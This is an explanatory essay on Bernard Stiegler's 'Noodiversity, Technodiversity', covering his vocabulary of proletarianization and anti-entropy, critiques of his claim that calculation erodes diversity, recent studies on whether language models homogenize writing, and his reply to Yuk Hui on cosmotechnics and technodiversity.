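# Bernard Stiegler's "Noodiversity, Technodiversity" and his call for a new theoretical computer science

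## What did Stiegler publish, and which ideas does it assume?

"Noodiversity, Technodiversity" is an essay that the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) wrote in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. It is Part One of a longer work whose title refers to "Elements of a New Economic Foundation" based on a renewal of computer science. Stiegler (2020) argues that an economy run by calculation destroys the diversity of human knowledge, which he calls "noodiversity", after "biodiversity" and the Greek *nous* (mind). He wants to rebuild economics and theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what machines can compute and with what resources, on foundations that protect this diversity. The term "technodiversity" comes from the Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui and means the plurality of technical traditions and possible technologies.

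Stiegler's lifelong subject was technics: tools, techniques and the know-how that goes with them. In *Technics and Time*, a series he began in 1994, he argued that philosophers had treated technics as marginal, although human memory and sense of time depend on it. In 2005 he co-founded Ars Industrialis, an association that called for an "industrial politics of spirit". In September 2018 he and the curator Hans Ulrich Obrist formed the Internation Collective, fifty-two people from the sciences, law, economics, medicine and the arts, to answer appeals about the climate by the UN Secretary-General and Greta Thunberg. Stiegler's *Bifurcate* (2021), the group's joint book, first came out in French in June 2020. Its foreword, dated 9 April 2020, repeats the demand for a new theoretical computer science and mentions an informal online working group that planned to publish proposals within months.

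### The two parts and their dates

Stiegler dates Part One in its first paragraph to 29 March 2020, twelve days into France's first lockdown. Daniel Ross translated it for the journal *Angelaki*, where it fills pages 67 to 80 of an issue on Hui's philosophy of technology. Sources disagree on whether the issue appeared before Stiegler died on 5 August. The British Library's record of the essay dates the issue to 3 July 2020, while Digital Milieu's page for the special issue, on Hui's own website, gives 6 August. By its cover date, the essay was published in Stiegler's lifetime, though he may never have seen the finished issue.

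Part One ends "To be continued". The continuation, "Megamachines, Forms of Reticulation and the Limits of Calculability", appeared posthumously in 2022 in the journal *Theory, Culture & Society*, again in Ross's translation. Bishop (2022), in *Bernard Stiegler and the Internation Project*, recalls that he and Stiegler had planned to work on the special section together. In his introduction to the second part, Ross says that it also ends with the promise of a sequel and that, as far as he knows, Stiegler ran out of time before delivering one. In Part One, Stiegler announces a relaunch of theoretical computer science but expressly holds back the central argument for it, so the lack of a further sequel matters to readers who want the full programme.

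### From the virus to computer science

The essay begins with a quarrel between two friends, the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben and the French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy. On 26 February 2020 Agamben published "Invention of an Epidemic". As E-International Relations' *State of Exception?* recounts, he took Italy's emergency measures as proof that governments now use the state of exception, the suspension of ordinary law in an emergency, as their normal way of ruling. Agamben had also likened the new virus to ordinary flu. Nancy (2020) replied the next day in *Viral Exception* that flu has a vaccine and that the new virus was about 30 times as deadly. He agreed that the exception was becoming the rule, but attributed this to the density of technical connections of every kind, which had made a "viral exception" possible in biology, information and culture. He thought governments merely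 carried out the exception and that attacking them was a distraction.

Stiegler accepts Nancy's diagnosis but has doubts about Nancy's leniency towards governments. He writes that such a crisis breeds resentment and a search for scapegoats, and that the only defence is a new critique of scientific, technological, economic and political power, including that of governments. The diagnosis leads him to technology, because long-distance transport had spread the virus and people in lockdown were alone with their "connections", dependent on software that a few platforms in two countries control. He therefore wants to reinterpret "biopolitics", Michel Foucault's term for the government of populations as living beings, as fundamentally a politics of technics.

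Stiegler then criticises his own profession. He holds that academics should turn a society's problems into questions it can think about, and that they failed to do this for computing. He says that European philosophers, the exponents of "French theory" and the heirs of Marx and of psychoanalysis all abandoned theoretical computer science, and he names only the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari as an exception. In his account, they left the field to ideologues of neoliberalism who mistake quantification for science. One reason he gives is that philosophers stopped practising mathematics. Another is that mathematics tended to merge with mathematical physics and with an obsolete picture of the world as a mechanism, a drift that Edmund Husserl had already described in *The Crisis of European Sciences*. Engineers then applied this mathematics through algorithms, with the help of a rudimentary cybernetics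 (the theory of control by feedback) and an information theory that Stiegler dismisses as "bricolage".

This charge is too sweeping as history. Alain Badiou, as central a figure in French philosophy as any, built an ontology on set theory, and Stiegler cites both the philosopher Pierre Livet on the difficulty of recursive functions and Hui's book *Recursivity and Contingency*. Stiegler also gives the charge barely a page and doesn't go through what any of the accused wrote. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that most of these thinkers wrote about the social effects of computers and left the theory of computation to others.

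### A weaver's gesture

Part One assumes a vocabulary that Stiegler had developed over twenty-five years. The example of a weaver at a hand loom can illustrate most of it. To make a patterned cloth, she raises some of the lengthwise threads, passes the shuttle between them, then raises others. She knows the order from memory and practice, and she learned it from another weaver.

Her loom is a product of *exosomatization*, the making of organs outside the body. Stiegler takes the idea from the American mathematician and biologist Alfred Lotka. In 1945 Lotka wrote that other animals evolve mainly through changes in their bodies, while human beings evolve increasingly through changes in their equipment, which he called "exosomatic evolution." Anne Alombert and Michał Krzykawski, who wrote the lexicon at the end of *Bifurcate*, add that human beings need such organs to survive, and that the organs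 in turn affect human minds and bodies. The weaver's fingers and attention, for example, have adapted to the loom.

Ross, introducing Stiegler's second part, defines *grammatization* as any process that lays out a flow in time as something spatial, discrete, analysable and reproducible. Writing does this to speech. The Jacquard loom did it to the gesture of lifting threads when it took over that work in the first years of the nineteenth century. The loom is controlled by a chain of punched cards, in which a hole raises a thread and a blank leaves it down. The cards turned one continuous movement into a row of yes-or-no positions that anyone can copy.

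The chain of cards is also a *tertiary retention*, a memory stored in an object. Stiegler adds this third kind of retention to the two in Husserl's analysis of time. Primary retention holds the note of a melody that has just sounded while the next one sounds, and secondary retention is the melody remembered the day after. Tertiary retention is the score or the recording, which outlasts anyone who remembers the melody. Stiegler's *For a Neganthropology* briefly defines tertiary retentions as "mnemotechnical traces". Every tool preserves something of the gestures that go with it, but Stiegler gives a special place to objects made for remembering, and he dates the first of them to the Upper Palaeolithic.

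If the weaver or her apprentice learns to read and punch the cards, her knowledge returns from the machine to a person, possibly enlarged. If she only minds the machine and mends broken threads, she has lost it. Stiegler calls this loss *proletarianization*. According to the lexicon in *Bifurcate*, it happens when knowledge is put into an object and people do not take it up again. Putting knowledge into an object does not by itself destroy it, since nobody can teach or learn without such supports. Poverty is not part of the definition, so a well-paid manager can be a proletarian in this sense.

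The lexicon divides the process into three cumulative historical stages. In the nineteenth century, industrial machinery took over the knowledge of how to make things. In the twentieth, advertising and the mass media took over the knowledge of how to live; the buyer of the cloth, for example, gets her taste from a campaign. In the twenty-first, digital technology takes over the knowledge of how to conceive. The punched cards have become a file, software proposes a pattern based on past sales, and the designer accepts it. Over these stages, technics has turned into *technology*, as Stiegler uses the two words. Technics, such as the hand loom, is empirical and belongs to know-how. Technology is rationalized technics, and calculation is inherent in it.

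The cards also preserved patterns that would have been lost when their makers died, and they let people combine patterns that no single weaver knew. Stiegler calls every technique a *pharmakon*, the Greek word for both remedy and poison. Plato has Socrates apply the word to writing, because writing both helps memory and weakens it. Whether a technique does more good or harm depends on the practices, schools and rules that people build around it.

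### Entropy and its opposites

The other half of the vocabulary comes from physics. Rudolf Clausius coined "entropy" in 1865, when physicists were working out how much useful work an engine can draw from heat. When a body at absolute temperature T reversibly absorbs a small amount of heat Q, its entropy rises by Q/T. If 1,000 joules pass from a boiler at 500 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin, and both are large enough to keep their temperatures steady, the boiler loses 2 joules per kelvin of entropy and the room gains about 3.3. Total entropy rises by about 1.3 joules per kelvin. The total energy is unchanged, but it is more spread out, and less of it can do useful work. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never decreases.

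Ludwig Boltzmann gave the quantity a statistical meaning:

S = k log W

Here W is the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside, and k is a constant. A state with more such arrangements is more probable. In *Anthropocene, exosomatization and negentropy*, Montévil, Stiegler and colleagues therefore describe the growth of entropy as a move from less probable to more probable states, in which improbable initial features disappear along with the traces of the past.

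In 1948 the American engineer Claude Shannon gave the same name to a measure of uncertainty in messages. For a source that emits symbols with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, independently of one another, the entropy per symbol is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. Take the loom's cards as the message. If each position is as likely to have a hole as not, H is 1 bit per position. If nine positions in ten have a hole, H falls to about 0.47. If every position has one, H is zero, because the next position can bring no surprise. Entropy in this sense is highest where the outcome is hardest to predict. Heat does not come into it; the resemblance to physics lies in the form of the equation, which in both fields deals with probabilities over a set of possible states. Stiegler's circle also uses the word more broadly. In the lexicon of *Bifurcate*, an entropic process is one in which a system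 exhausts its potential for renewal, or in which the probable eliminates the improbable, and the authors apply this to species, cultures and knowledge.

Living things seem to go the other way, since they build order and keep it up for years. They do not break the second law, because they are open systems that take in energy and matter and release entropy to their surroundings. In *What Is Life?* (1944) the physicist Erwin Schrödinger proposed to measure their order by entropy with its sign reversed. *Negentropy concept revisited* (2019) gives his formula:

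−(entropy) = k log (1/D)

D stands for disorder, so negative entropy increases as disorder decreases. Schrödinger suggested that an organism absorbs negative entropy from its environment, mainly in food. The physicist Léon Brillouin later shortened the name to *negentropy*.

Montévil and colleagues explain why reversing the sign of entropy does not capture what is special about an organism. Cooling lowers entropy, so by that measure a great ice age would count as a gain, though it would kill most living things. Some of a cell's work also raises entropy. Diffusion, a textbook case of entropy production, carries a compound from where the cell makes it to the places where it has a function.

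The mathematician Giuseppe Longo and the physicist Francis Bailly wanted a separate magnitude for biological organization. Bailly and Longo (2008), in *Biological Organization and Negative Entropy*, still used Schrödinger's term, but they already defined the thing by its own components, as a weighted sum

K = αK_c + βK_m + γK_f

with weights that add up to 1. K_c concerns the differentiation of cells into lineages, K_m the shapes and structures of organs, and K_f functional relations such as metabolic and neural networks. By 2009 they were calling it *anti-entropy*, and Maël Montévil, a theoretical biologist, developed it further with Longo. Buiatti and Longo (2011), in *Randomness and Multi-level Interactions in Biology*, illustrate what one would count: the links in a cellular network, the number of differentiated tissues, the fractal dimension of a lung (above 2 in mammals, while a frog's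 lung has an ordinary two-dimensional surface).

Negentropy is entropy with a minus sign, so equal amounts of the two add up to zero. Anti-entropy is a different quantity that does not cancel entropy. An organism has both entropy and anti-entropy at once, and it produces entropy through the same activity that maintains its organization. Buiatti and Longo took only the name from anti-matter, because matter and anti-matter produce gamma radiation when they meet, instead of leaving nothing. They find positive anti-entropy only in living things, whereas the negentropy of a block of metal rises whenever it cools.

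Anti-entropy also differs in being relative to an organized whole, since a heart has a function only within an organism, and in being historical. Montévil and colleagues distinguish sustaining anti-entropy, which an organism does by using functional novelties that arose in the past, from producing new anti-entropy, which happens when a novelty appears that nobody could have listed beforehand. Stiegler did not always distinguish anti-entropy from negative entropy, or negentropy. Stiegler (2018) treats "anti-entropy" as Bailly and Longo's name for what Schrödinger had called negative entropy, but in the 2020 essay he lists negentropy and anti-entropy separately.

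Stiegler coined his own versions of these terms for human beings. In French, *entropie* and *anthropie* sound the same, and in a passage that the Diffractions Collective quote, he asks for entropy to be spelt "with an 'a' & an 'h'". *Anthropy* is the entropy that human activity produces, in a broad sense that includes both the coal a steam-powered mill burns and the sameness of the cloth it makes. *Neganthropy* is the organization and variety that people create against this by practising knowledge, as when weavers and dyers learn to use the new loom to make a cloth that no one had planned. The lexicon in *Bifurcate* connects both terms to the pharmakon. It says that bodily organs always produce order locally and for a time, while artificial organs can increase either anthropy or neganthropy. The lexicon adds a third term, *anti-anthropy*, because knowledge hardens into dogma and institutions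 become closed to change. For example, a weavers' guild that once spread a new skill may later forbid any departure from it. Anti-anthropy is the capacity to renew such a body of knowledge by changing its rules.

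## Why does Stiegler say that calculation eliminates diversity?

Stiegler compresses his main argument into about two pages in the middle of Part One. Stiegler (2018), in *The Neganthropocene*, had already set out much of it in thirteen points on capitalism and knowledge. Put in order, the argument has six steps:

1. Calculation favours the probable. Computers rank, recommend, forecast and price by working out what is most likely, and people and firms act on the results.
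2. The improbable is diversity, both biological and noetic. A world that runs on calculation therefore tends to eliminate the diverse, and Stiegler calls this tendency entropic.
3. Capitalism has become an *epistēmē*, a regime of knowledge. It exists physically, in the networked machines that firms own, and it joins up instruments as different as statistics, logistics, marketing, citation counts and fitness trackers.
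4. This regime operates through information, meaning whatever machines can calculate. Once an exchange between people takes the form of information, a market can calculate it too.
5. The regime is also an "anti-epistēmē", because it grows only through proletarianization, the loss of people's knowledge to machines.
6. Calculation cannot cover everything. What it leaves out returns as unforeseen shocks, and only diverse practices that people have protected from calculation could withstand them.

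Stiegler cites Chris Anderson as an example of the anti-epistēmē. In 2008 Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, announced "The End of Theory", arguing that with enough data, correlations would make explanations unnecessary. Another example is Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank. Stiegler takes Greenspan's testimony to Congress in October 2008 as an admission that even he had lost the knowledge his job required.

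Stiegler's best example of a shock is the stock-market crash of 1987. Afterwards, he writes, the American market authorities wanted automated trading programs to differ from one another, because similar programs reinforce a fall in prices. The pandemic is a weaker example, because epidemiologists had warned of one for years, and many of their warnings were based on calculations.

Whether calculation favours the probable depends on the rule for using the probabilities it yields. Suppose that 60 per cent of writers end a phrase with one word and 40 per cent with another. A phone keyboard always proposes the more common word, and half the writers accept whatever it proposes. That word's share rises to 80 per cent, and if the cycle repeats, to 90. If the keyboard instead proposed the two words in the proportions 60 to 40, their shares would stay the same on average. Stiegler has the first kind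 of rule in mind. He borrows the idea that online services reduce language to averages, and so alter it, from Frédéric Kaplan, who studies what he calls "linguistic capitalism". Stiegler objects that languages evolve through exceptions.

Stiegler's equation of the improbable with diversity is looser still. Diversity among four practices is greatest when all are equally common, but then none is especially improbable. If one practice has a 97 per cent share and the other three have 1 per cent each, three practices are improbable and there is hardly any diversity. Stiegler also uses "improbable" both for the toxic surprise, the "black swan", and for the beneficial variety that would protect against it.

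### Hayek, Simon and the early web

Stiegler traces the regime's history through the economist Friedrich Hayek and Herbert Simon, an American economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence. He writes that they met while the Mont Pelerin Society was restoring liberal economic doctrine after the Second World War. In his account, both saw the market as a system of information and believed that everything good can be calculated in its terms. He says they also saw democracy as a space of free information, which he takes to mean the freedom to make everything calculable. He thinks real democracy protects diversity, and he dismisses both majorities and minorities as "accounting concepts".

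Stiegler cites no source for the meeting, and he reads both men one-sidedly. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Hayek argued that no central planner can gather the knowledge an economy needs, because much of it concerns local circumstances that only the person on the spot knows. Simon argued that people cannot calculate the best option, so they settle for one that is good enough. Stiegler could have used Hayek's premise, though he and Hayek disagree about prices. Hayek thought that a price lets people benefit from local knowledge they don't have, while Stiegler thinks that it reduces such knowledge to a number.

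Stiegler dates the hope that computing would develop differently to roughly 1985–2005. The free software movement took shape around 1985 at Berkeley and MIT, among programmers who shared their code and the knowledge they gained by writing it. Following the philosopher André Gorz, Stiegler regards this as a break with two centuries of industrial division of labour. The public launch of the World Wide Web spread the hope much more widely. He says this hope faded when social networks and smartphones displaced the earlier web, and that the 2008 financial crisis then sped up the move to platforms.

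Stiegler explains the reversal with a passage from Marx in which the means of production make use of the worker, and he suggests replacing "worker" with "contributor". People who post, rate and tag on a platform contribute knowledge, but the platform turns them into functions of its system. This history is evidence against the view that computers inherently destroy knowledge. Stiegler's phrase for these hopes, "lost illusions", is too final, since volunteers still write Wikipedia and free software still runs much of the internet.

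### Does homogenization raise entropy?

By calling the elimination of diversity entropic, Stiegler runs into trouble with both Shannon's definition and Boltzmann's. Take a region with four ways of weaving, each used by a quarter of the weavers. The Shannon entropy is 2 bits. Now let one way take over 97 per cent and leave 1 per cent for each of the others:

H = −(0.97 log₂ 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.24 bits

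Raising 2 to the power H gives the "effective number" of practices, which is the number of equally common practices that would have the same entropy. This number falls from 4 to 1.18. Ecologists measure species diversity this way, and *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) applies the same index to the claims that language models make. Homogenization lowers Shannon entropy, although Stiegler describes it as an increase in entropy.

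Boltzmann's method of counting arrangements leads to the same result. There are about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ ways to assign 100 weavers evenly to four practices, but only 970,200 ways to assign 97 to one particular practice and one to each of the others. If weavers chose at random, nearly equal shares would be overwhelmingly likely. Producing a monoculture therefore takes some pressure, such as imitation, cheap machinery or a ranking algorithm.

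Stiegler partly concedes the difficulty. He calls the measurement of negentropy an unsolved problem and admits that what appears entropic from one angle is negentropic from another. He also prefers the terms "anthropy" and "neganthropy" because he thinks information theory cannot deal with beings who make artificial organs.

Stiegler's best defence is that by "entropy" he means the levelling of differences between places. Claude Lévi-Strauss used the word this way at the end of *Tristes Tropiques* (1955), where he proposed renaming anthropology "entropology", the study of how organized forms disintegrate. He reasoned that every conversation and printed line evens out a difference in information between people, and that this difference was a kind of organization. Similarly, a heat engine needs a hot body and a cold one, and it stops when their temperatures are equal.

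Stiegler rejects the conclusion that human beings only break structures down. He replies that plants and animals also increase entropy while they build their own order, and that technical life intensifies both processes. He adds that order can be temporary and still have value.

Two villages of equal size can illustrate what the defence covers. At first, everyone in one weaves and everyone in the other makes baskets. The villages may then teach each other until half the people in each weave and half make baskets, or weaving may replace basketry in both.

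| | Entropy within each village | Difference between villages | Entropy of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own craft | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| They exchange crafts | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Weaving replaces basketry | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The difference between the villages is the entropy of both together minus the average entropy within each. It measures how much you learn about a person's craft by finding out where they live.

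Exchange resembles the mixing of two gases once the partition between them is gone. Entropy rises within each village, so Lévi-Strauss's word fits. Monoculture has no counterpart in the mixing of gases, because gas molecules can't change kind the way basket makers can give up their craft. Both processes make places more alike, but after an exchange both crafts survive and each villager has more to choose from. Stiegler uses one word for both, although a policy could keep basketry alive without stopping the villages from meeting.

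Anti-entropy includes two things that this calculation leaves out, organization and novelty. If the weavers carry their yarn in the basket makers' baskets, the loss of one craft harms the other, but the shares alone do not show this. Shannon's formula also requires a list of possibilities, and if a villager who knows both crafts invents a third, that craft was not on the list. Stiegler's "improbable" is most defensible if it refers to this kind of novelty. On this reading, he objects that calculation weakens people's ability to produce what is not yet on any list. That ability is harder to measure, however. Bailly and Longo could name the components of an organism's organization, but Stiegler names none for a culture.

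In the French master's thesis *Un avenir commun au sein de la société numérique*, Vanvlasselaer (2025) proposes measuring neganthropy as a marker of cultural diversity. Vanvlasselaer also suggests tracking how far digital technology has "disrupted" a sector by how much knowledge still circulates in it. In the thesis's example, if almost no knowledge of cooking circulates in a McDonald's restaurant, the sector is highly standardized. Vanvlasselaer gives no formula or unit, so the proposal can't yet produce a result.

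Vanvlasselaer also concedes that physical entropy is a solid concept because it can be calculated and follows a law, and that anthropy has no such law. Vanvlasselaer then postulates one, by analogy with the statistical argument that disorder grows. The example of the 100 weavers counts against this, because chance alone would spread people across practices.

### Do language models narrow what people write?

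Language models are a good test case, because they calculate probable continuations of a text and many people now write with them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted the answers into numerical vectors and measured their similarity on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. One model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the team asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller cluster compared it to a weaver.

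Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this example with 15 newer models and 750 answers. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, and many other images, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, appeared less often. The effective number of images was 6.23, but much of this variety came from answers that offered several metaphors. The effective number was only 1.86 among the 617 answers with a single metaphor.

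Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is that the original study's yardstick was unrelated answers, which are bound to score low. They instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so the convergence is real but smaller. Neither team reports a human baseline, which matters because people have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The most effective rewordings of the request reduced the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48 to about 35 per cent, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

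By contrast, a larger study by Wright and colleagues found that in most model families, newer versions made more diverse claims than older ones. The researchers questioned 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, on 155 topics and grouped 70 million claims by meaning. The top pages of a Google search were still at least 18.7 per cent more diverse than the most diverse model, GPT-5. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones.

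All three studies measure what models write, while Stiegler's claim is about people. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, came closer to testing his claim by having a model rewrite 1,375 student essays in three ways. They compared the results with the originals and with essays the model wrote alone, 6,875 texts in all. Variation in how the essays held together fell by 70 to 78 per cent, but the range of perspectives widened. Variety in the depth of argument also fell, but it rose when the model received more specific instructions.

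The students never used the model, so the experiment could not show whether anyone's thinking had changed. In one of the earlier experiments with human writers that *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes, Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made the stories more alike. This evidence supports a modest version of Stiegler's first step, in which models favour common answers by default and users can partly correct for this. To find proletarianization, researchers would have to test whether people who have long written with a model can still produce varied work without it.

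### Is capitalism the cause?

If such narrowing occurs, its cause may lie in the technology or in the firms that run it for profit. The article *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism*, in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, criticises Stiegler for treating the loss of knowledge, rather than capitalism, as the main problem. He said in one of his last interviews that he wanted to end capitalism for good, yet his history is driven mainly by new technology and barely mentions the pursuit of profit. For example, he starts the industrial revolution with the meeting of James Watt and the entrepreneur Matthew Boulton, and leaves out the cheap labour that helped steam replace water power. If even Greenspan counts as a proletarian, the term also no longer distinguishes workers from owners.

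The article traces this outlook to Italian and French readings of the "Fragment on Machines", a passage in Marx's notebooks of 1857–58. It argues that over several decades these readers came to discuss knowledge and machines apart from the accumulation of capital. Like them, Stiegler expected automation to cause mass unemployment. The article disputes this with evidence that countries with many robots have tended to keep their jobs. It also forecast that self-driving vehicles were very unlikely to arrive in our lifetimes. That now looks wrong, since driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but the main objection does not depend on it.

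Stiegler's text allows a partial reply. In *The Neganthropocene*, he treats capitalism itself as the epistēmē and says that "the profitability requirements of shareholders" determine how networks and data are organized. He also has reason to treat the loss of knowledge as the wider problem. He compares a society made totally transparent by computation to what the Russian writer Alexander Zinoviev saw as the basis of Stalinism, so abolishing private profit would not be enough to prevent such a society. Against Marx, he argues that workers who have lost their knowledge cannot be the force that overcomes capitalism.

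But he also calls his programme "certainly not an exit from capitalism", which weakens much of the article's political criticism. He names the demands of shareholders, too, without showing why they lead firms to favour the probable. Ordinary economics could supply the reason. A chain saves money by using one recipe in a thousand restaurants instead of hiring a thousand skilled cooks, and advertisers pay more for users whose behaviour they can predict. The profit motive would then be a premise of the argument, and the pressure towards sameness would vary with who owns the machines and how they earn money from them.

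## How does Stiegler answer Yuk Hui on technodiversity?

In the second half of Part One, Stiegler addresses Yuk Hui and asks whether cultures can still develop technology in their own ways. Stiegler had written the preface to Hui's first book, according to Hui's website, Digital Milieu. Hui denies that technology is one thing that all cultures share. Stiegler welcomes Hui's call for technodiversity, but his own theory assumes that technical evolution has universal directions, and he tries to show that the two ideas are compatible.

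### Hui's case from China

In *The Question Concerning Technology in China*, Hui (2016) hypothesizes that technics, as "certain European philosophers" define it, never existed in China. The Chinese made tools, and Hui finds it almost impossible to deny that tools everywhere extend the body or store memory. But he claims that cultures have understood their tools differently and that no single philosophical concept covers all these understandings.

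Part of his evidence comes from myths about the origin of techniques. In Greek myth, the Titan Prometheus steals fire for human beings, and Zeus punishes him. In Chinese myth, techniques come from ancient tribal leaders whom people recognized as gods only after their deaths, and getting them involves no theft or rebellion against the gods. One of these leaders, Shennong, the "divine farmer", invented agriculture and medicine, and risked poisoning himself by trying hundreds of plants to find out which were edible.

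Hui provisionally defines *cosmotechnics* as "the unification between the cosmic order and the moral order through technical activities". Chinese medicine, for example, describes the body in terms that Chinese cosmology uses for the world, such as yin and yang. The Confucian *Book of Rites* has a long section on ritual vessels, because in Confucian thought people can maintain morality only if they use these objects properly. In Hui's view, modern Europe also has a cosmotechnics, which separates nature from culture and treats the cosmos as a stock of resources.

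Hui returns to these traditions for a practical reason. After Britain defeated China in the Opium Wars of the mid-nineteenth century, Chinese reformers tried to import Western technology as a set of instruments without changing Chinese thought. According to Hui, they failed because the technology changed the thought as well. He rejects cultural purity, since techniques have always passed between peoples, but he wants China to rework its traditional categories so that it can adopt digital technology without simply joining a uniform global system. Eduardo Barros Mariutti, of the economics institute at the University of Campinas in Brazil, adds a political reason for the concept, because belief in one universal technics encourages people to rank societies as more or less advanced.

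### Light through different bodies

Hui and Stiegler both draw on the French prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan, who wanted to explain why tools around the world are similar in some ways and different in others. He distinguished a universal technical tendency, a general direction that technical evolution can take anywhere, from a technical fact, the particular form that one group gives it. All wheels are round, which belongs to the tendency, but whether a group's wheels have spokes is a technical fact. A tendency need not prevail everywhere. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, but as far as archaeologists know they built no carts.

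In *Milieu et techniques* (1945), Leroi-Gourhan compares a tendency to a beam of light, which acquires different properties as it passes through different bodies. Daniel Ross quotes the passage in his introduction to Stiegler's second part and explains that the tendency first crosses the *interior milieu*, the past that a group shares through its artefacts and that forms its culture. It then meets the *exterior milieu*, the world outside the group, with its geography, climate and ecosystems. Objects take shape where the two milieus meet. In *Machine and Sovereignty* (2024), Hui repeats two of Leroi-Gourhan's examples: religious tradition influenced the handle of a Lapp spoon, and the bowl of a Japanese spoon recalls the shell that people once tied to a stick. A group's techniques also form a *technical milieu*, which extends beyond the group because neighbours trade and copy.

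In 2016 Hui thought that this scheme left too little room for cosmology. He stated the problem as an antinomy, Kant's term for a pair of opposed claims that both seem well founded. The thesis is that technics is universal, because it extends the body and stores memory everywhere, and local circumstances explain the differences. The antithesis is that technics is not universal, because it depends on each culture's cosmology.

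### Stiegler's reply

Stiegler reads this as an apparent objection to Leroi-Gourhan and therefore to his own work. He replies that a tendency always exists together with a *counter-tendency*, an idea he finds in Nietzsche and in the philosophers Henri Bergson and Gilbert Simondon. Bergson thought that societies develop in one direction until they reach an extreme, and that an opposite tendency then takes over. Hui compares this to the swing of a pendulum. A universal tendency therefore doesn't mean that all peoples must end up with the same machines. If a tendency met no resistance, Stiegler writes, it would no longer be a tendency but a state, which he identifies with death. He adds that milieus are always plural, just as language exists only as particular languages, dialects and personal ways of speaking.

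In his account, how a tendency turns out depends on memory technologies such as written records. Stiegler follows Leroi-Gourhan in holding that animals store memory in the species, whereas human beings store it in the group (Lemmens and Hui, 2017, *Reframing the Technosphere*). Temples, courts and academies rely on such stores, and these stores affect which techniques people accept and what they do with them. Silk weavers in Suzhou and Lyon, for instance, could work on similar looms but weave different cloths because their pattern books and guild rules differed.

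Stiegler argues that digital machines have now merged memory technologies with all the others. The weavers' looms, pattern files, orders and training videos can run on the same kind of computer. Even Chinese script passes through this system, since people often type the sound of a word in Latin letters and choose from characters that the software ranks by likelihood. Ross explains that memory technologies and other technologies used to be entwined but distinct, and that their changing relation helped produce variety. He thinks standardized computing has largely replaced this play of tendency and counter-tendency with a fixed state of affairs.

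The last step of Stiegler's reply concerns the exterior milieu, the space between groups through which techniques used to travel. Groups shared this space, but it also kept them apart. Stiegler holds that connections now saturate it, so a single technical milieu covers the planet and leaves no outside from which groups could renew their differences. Ross writes more cautiously that there is "barely any" exterior milieu. He concludes that universality and diversity are compatible in principle, but that groups are losing the variety they used to draw on in a crisis.

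Digital machines may have intensified this process, but the chronology counts against blaming them for so much of it. Leroi-Gourhan already observed in 1945 that local cultures were letting the technical tendency through more and more directly. Hui himself traces the process back to the nineteenth century, when East Asian countries imported Western technology to avoid defeat and colonization, and railways spread the same products and tastes.

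The phrase "a single technical milieu" is also ambiguous, because it could mean one system or several systems of the same kind. Stiegler writes that the main platforms belong to two countries, and China has its own search engines, payment systems and social networks. He could answer that these are all systems of the same kind, and Hui does list Tencent and Alibaba alongside Google and Facebook. But then the outside has disappeared because engineers everywhere build to similar designs, which they could change, not because the planet has run out of room.

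### Redirecting platforms or varying programs

Stiegler briefly considers two responses. One comes from left-wing accelerationists such as Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who would rather take over advanced technology than slow it down, and want to redirect platforms towards social justice and a more rational economy. Stiegler only asks whether this is the right course, but he has reason to doubt it, given his premises, because a platform with better owners could still run every kind of memory through the same calculations.

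Hui objects to accelerationism more directly. He associates it with "Prometheanism", the belief that technology can free people from the constraints of modern life, and warns that applying this belief worldwide, as if every culture had a Prometheus, risks "a more subtle form of colonialism". In *Machine and Sovereignty* he also gives an example of how little an open platform may change. Many programmers contributed to Android because it was open source, but Google still decides which applications stay and which phones can install a new version. An accelerationist could fairly reply that the problem is Google's ownership, and that public ownership might give local groups the means to build something different.

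The other response is to make technology itself more varied. Stiegler compares this loosely to the "idiomatization" of trading programs, which he says the American authorities demanded after the 1987 stock-market crash. His history is doubtful. The presidential task force on the crash chiefly recommended closer coordination between markets and temporary halts in trading. Stiegler also says that the Treasury Secretary, James Baker, set off the crash by suggesting that prices were too high, whereas accounts of the crash usually mention Baker's remarks about the dollar and West German interest rates.

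Ross says that technodiversity must surely involve more than this kind of variation in software. If half the programs in a market bought whenever the other half sold, prices might be steadier, but every program would still treat a company as a series of prices and trade for profit. Ross's wider complaint is that all technical innovation follows one view of thinking as computation and serves one economic model, and different trading programs leave both in place. Hui makes a similar point about personalized consumer goods, whose variety he calls "a multiplication based on homogeneity".

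### Does the reply meet Hui's objection?

Stiegler explains how technical differences survive or disappear, but he says little about what non-Western thought could contribute. He discusses no Chinese thinker in Part One apart from Hui. He remarks that the West owed its dominance partly to Chinese printing, navigation and explosives, and he approaches the Chinese script through Leibniz, who had studied it closely. He suggests that the script may contain something that has always escaped the Western mind, and he and Hui had long hoped to hold a symposium in China on such questions. In his lectures at Nanjing, however, he told Chinese students that Greece had become their history as well as his, through the spread of writing techniques, mathematics and capitalism. Hui could accept this as a description of the present, but he wants to change it.

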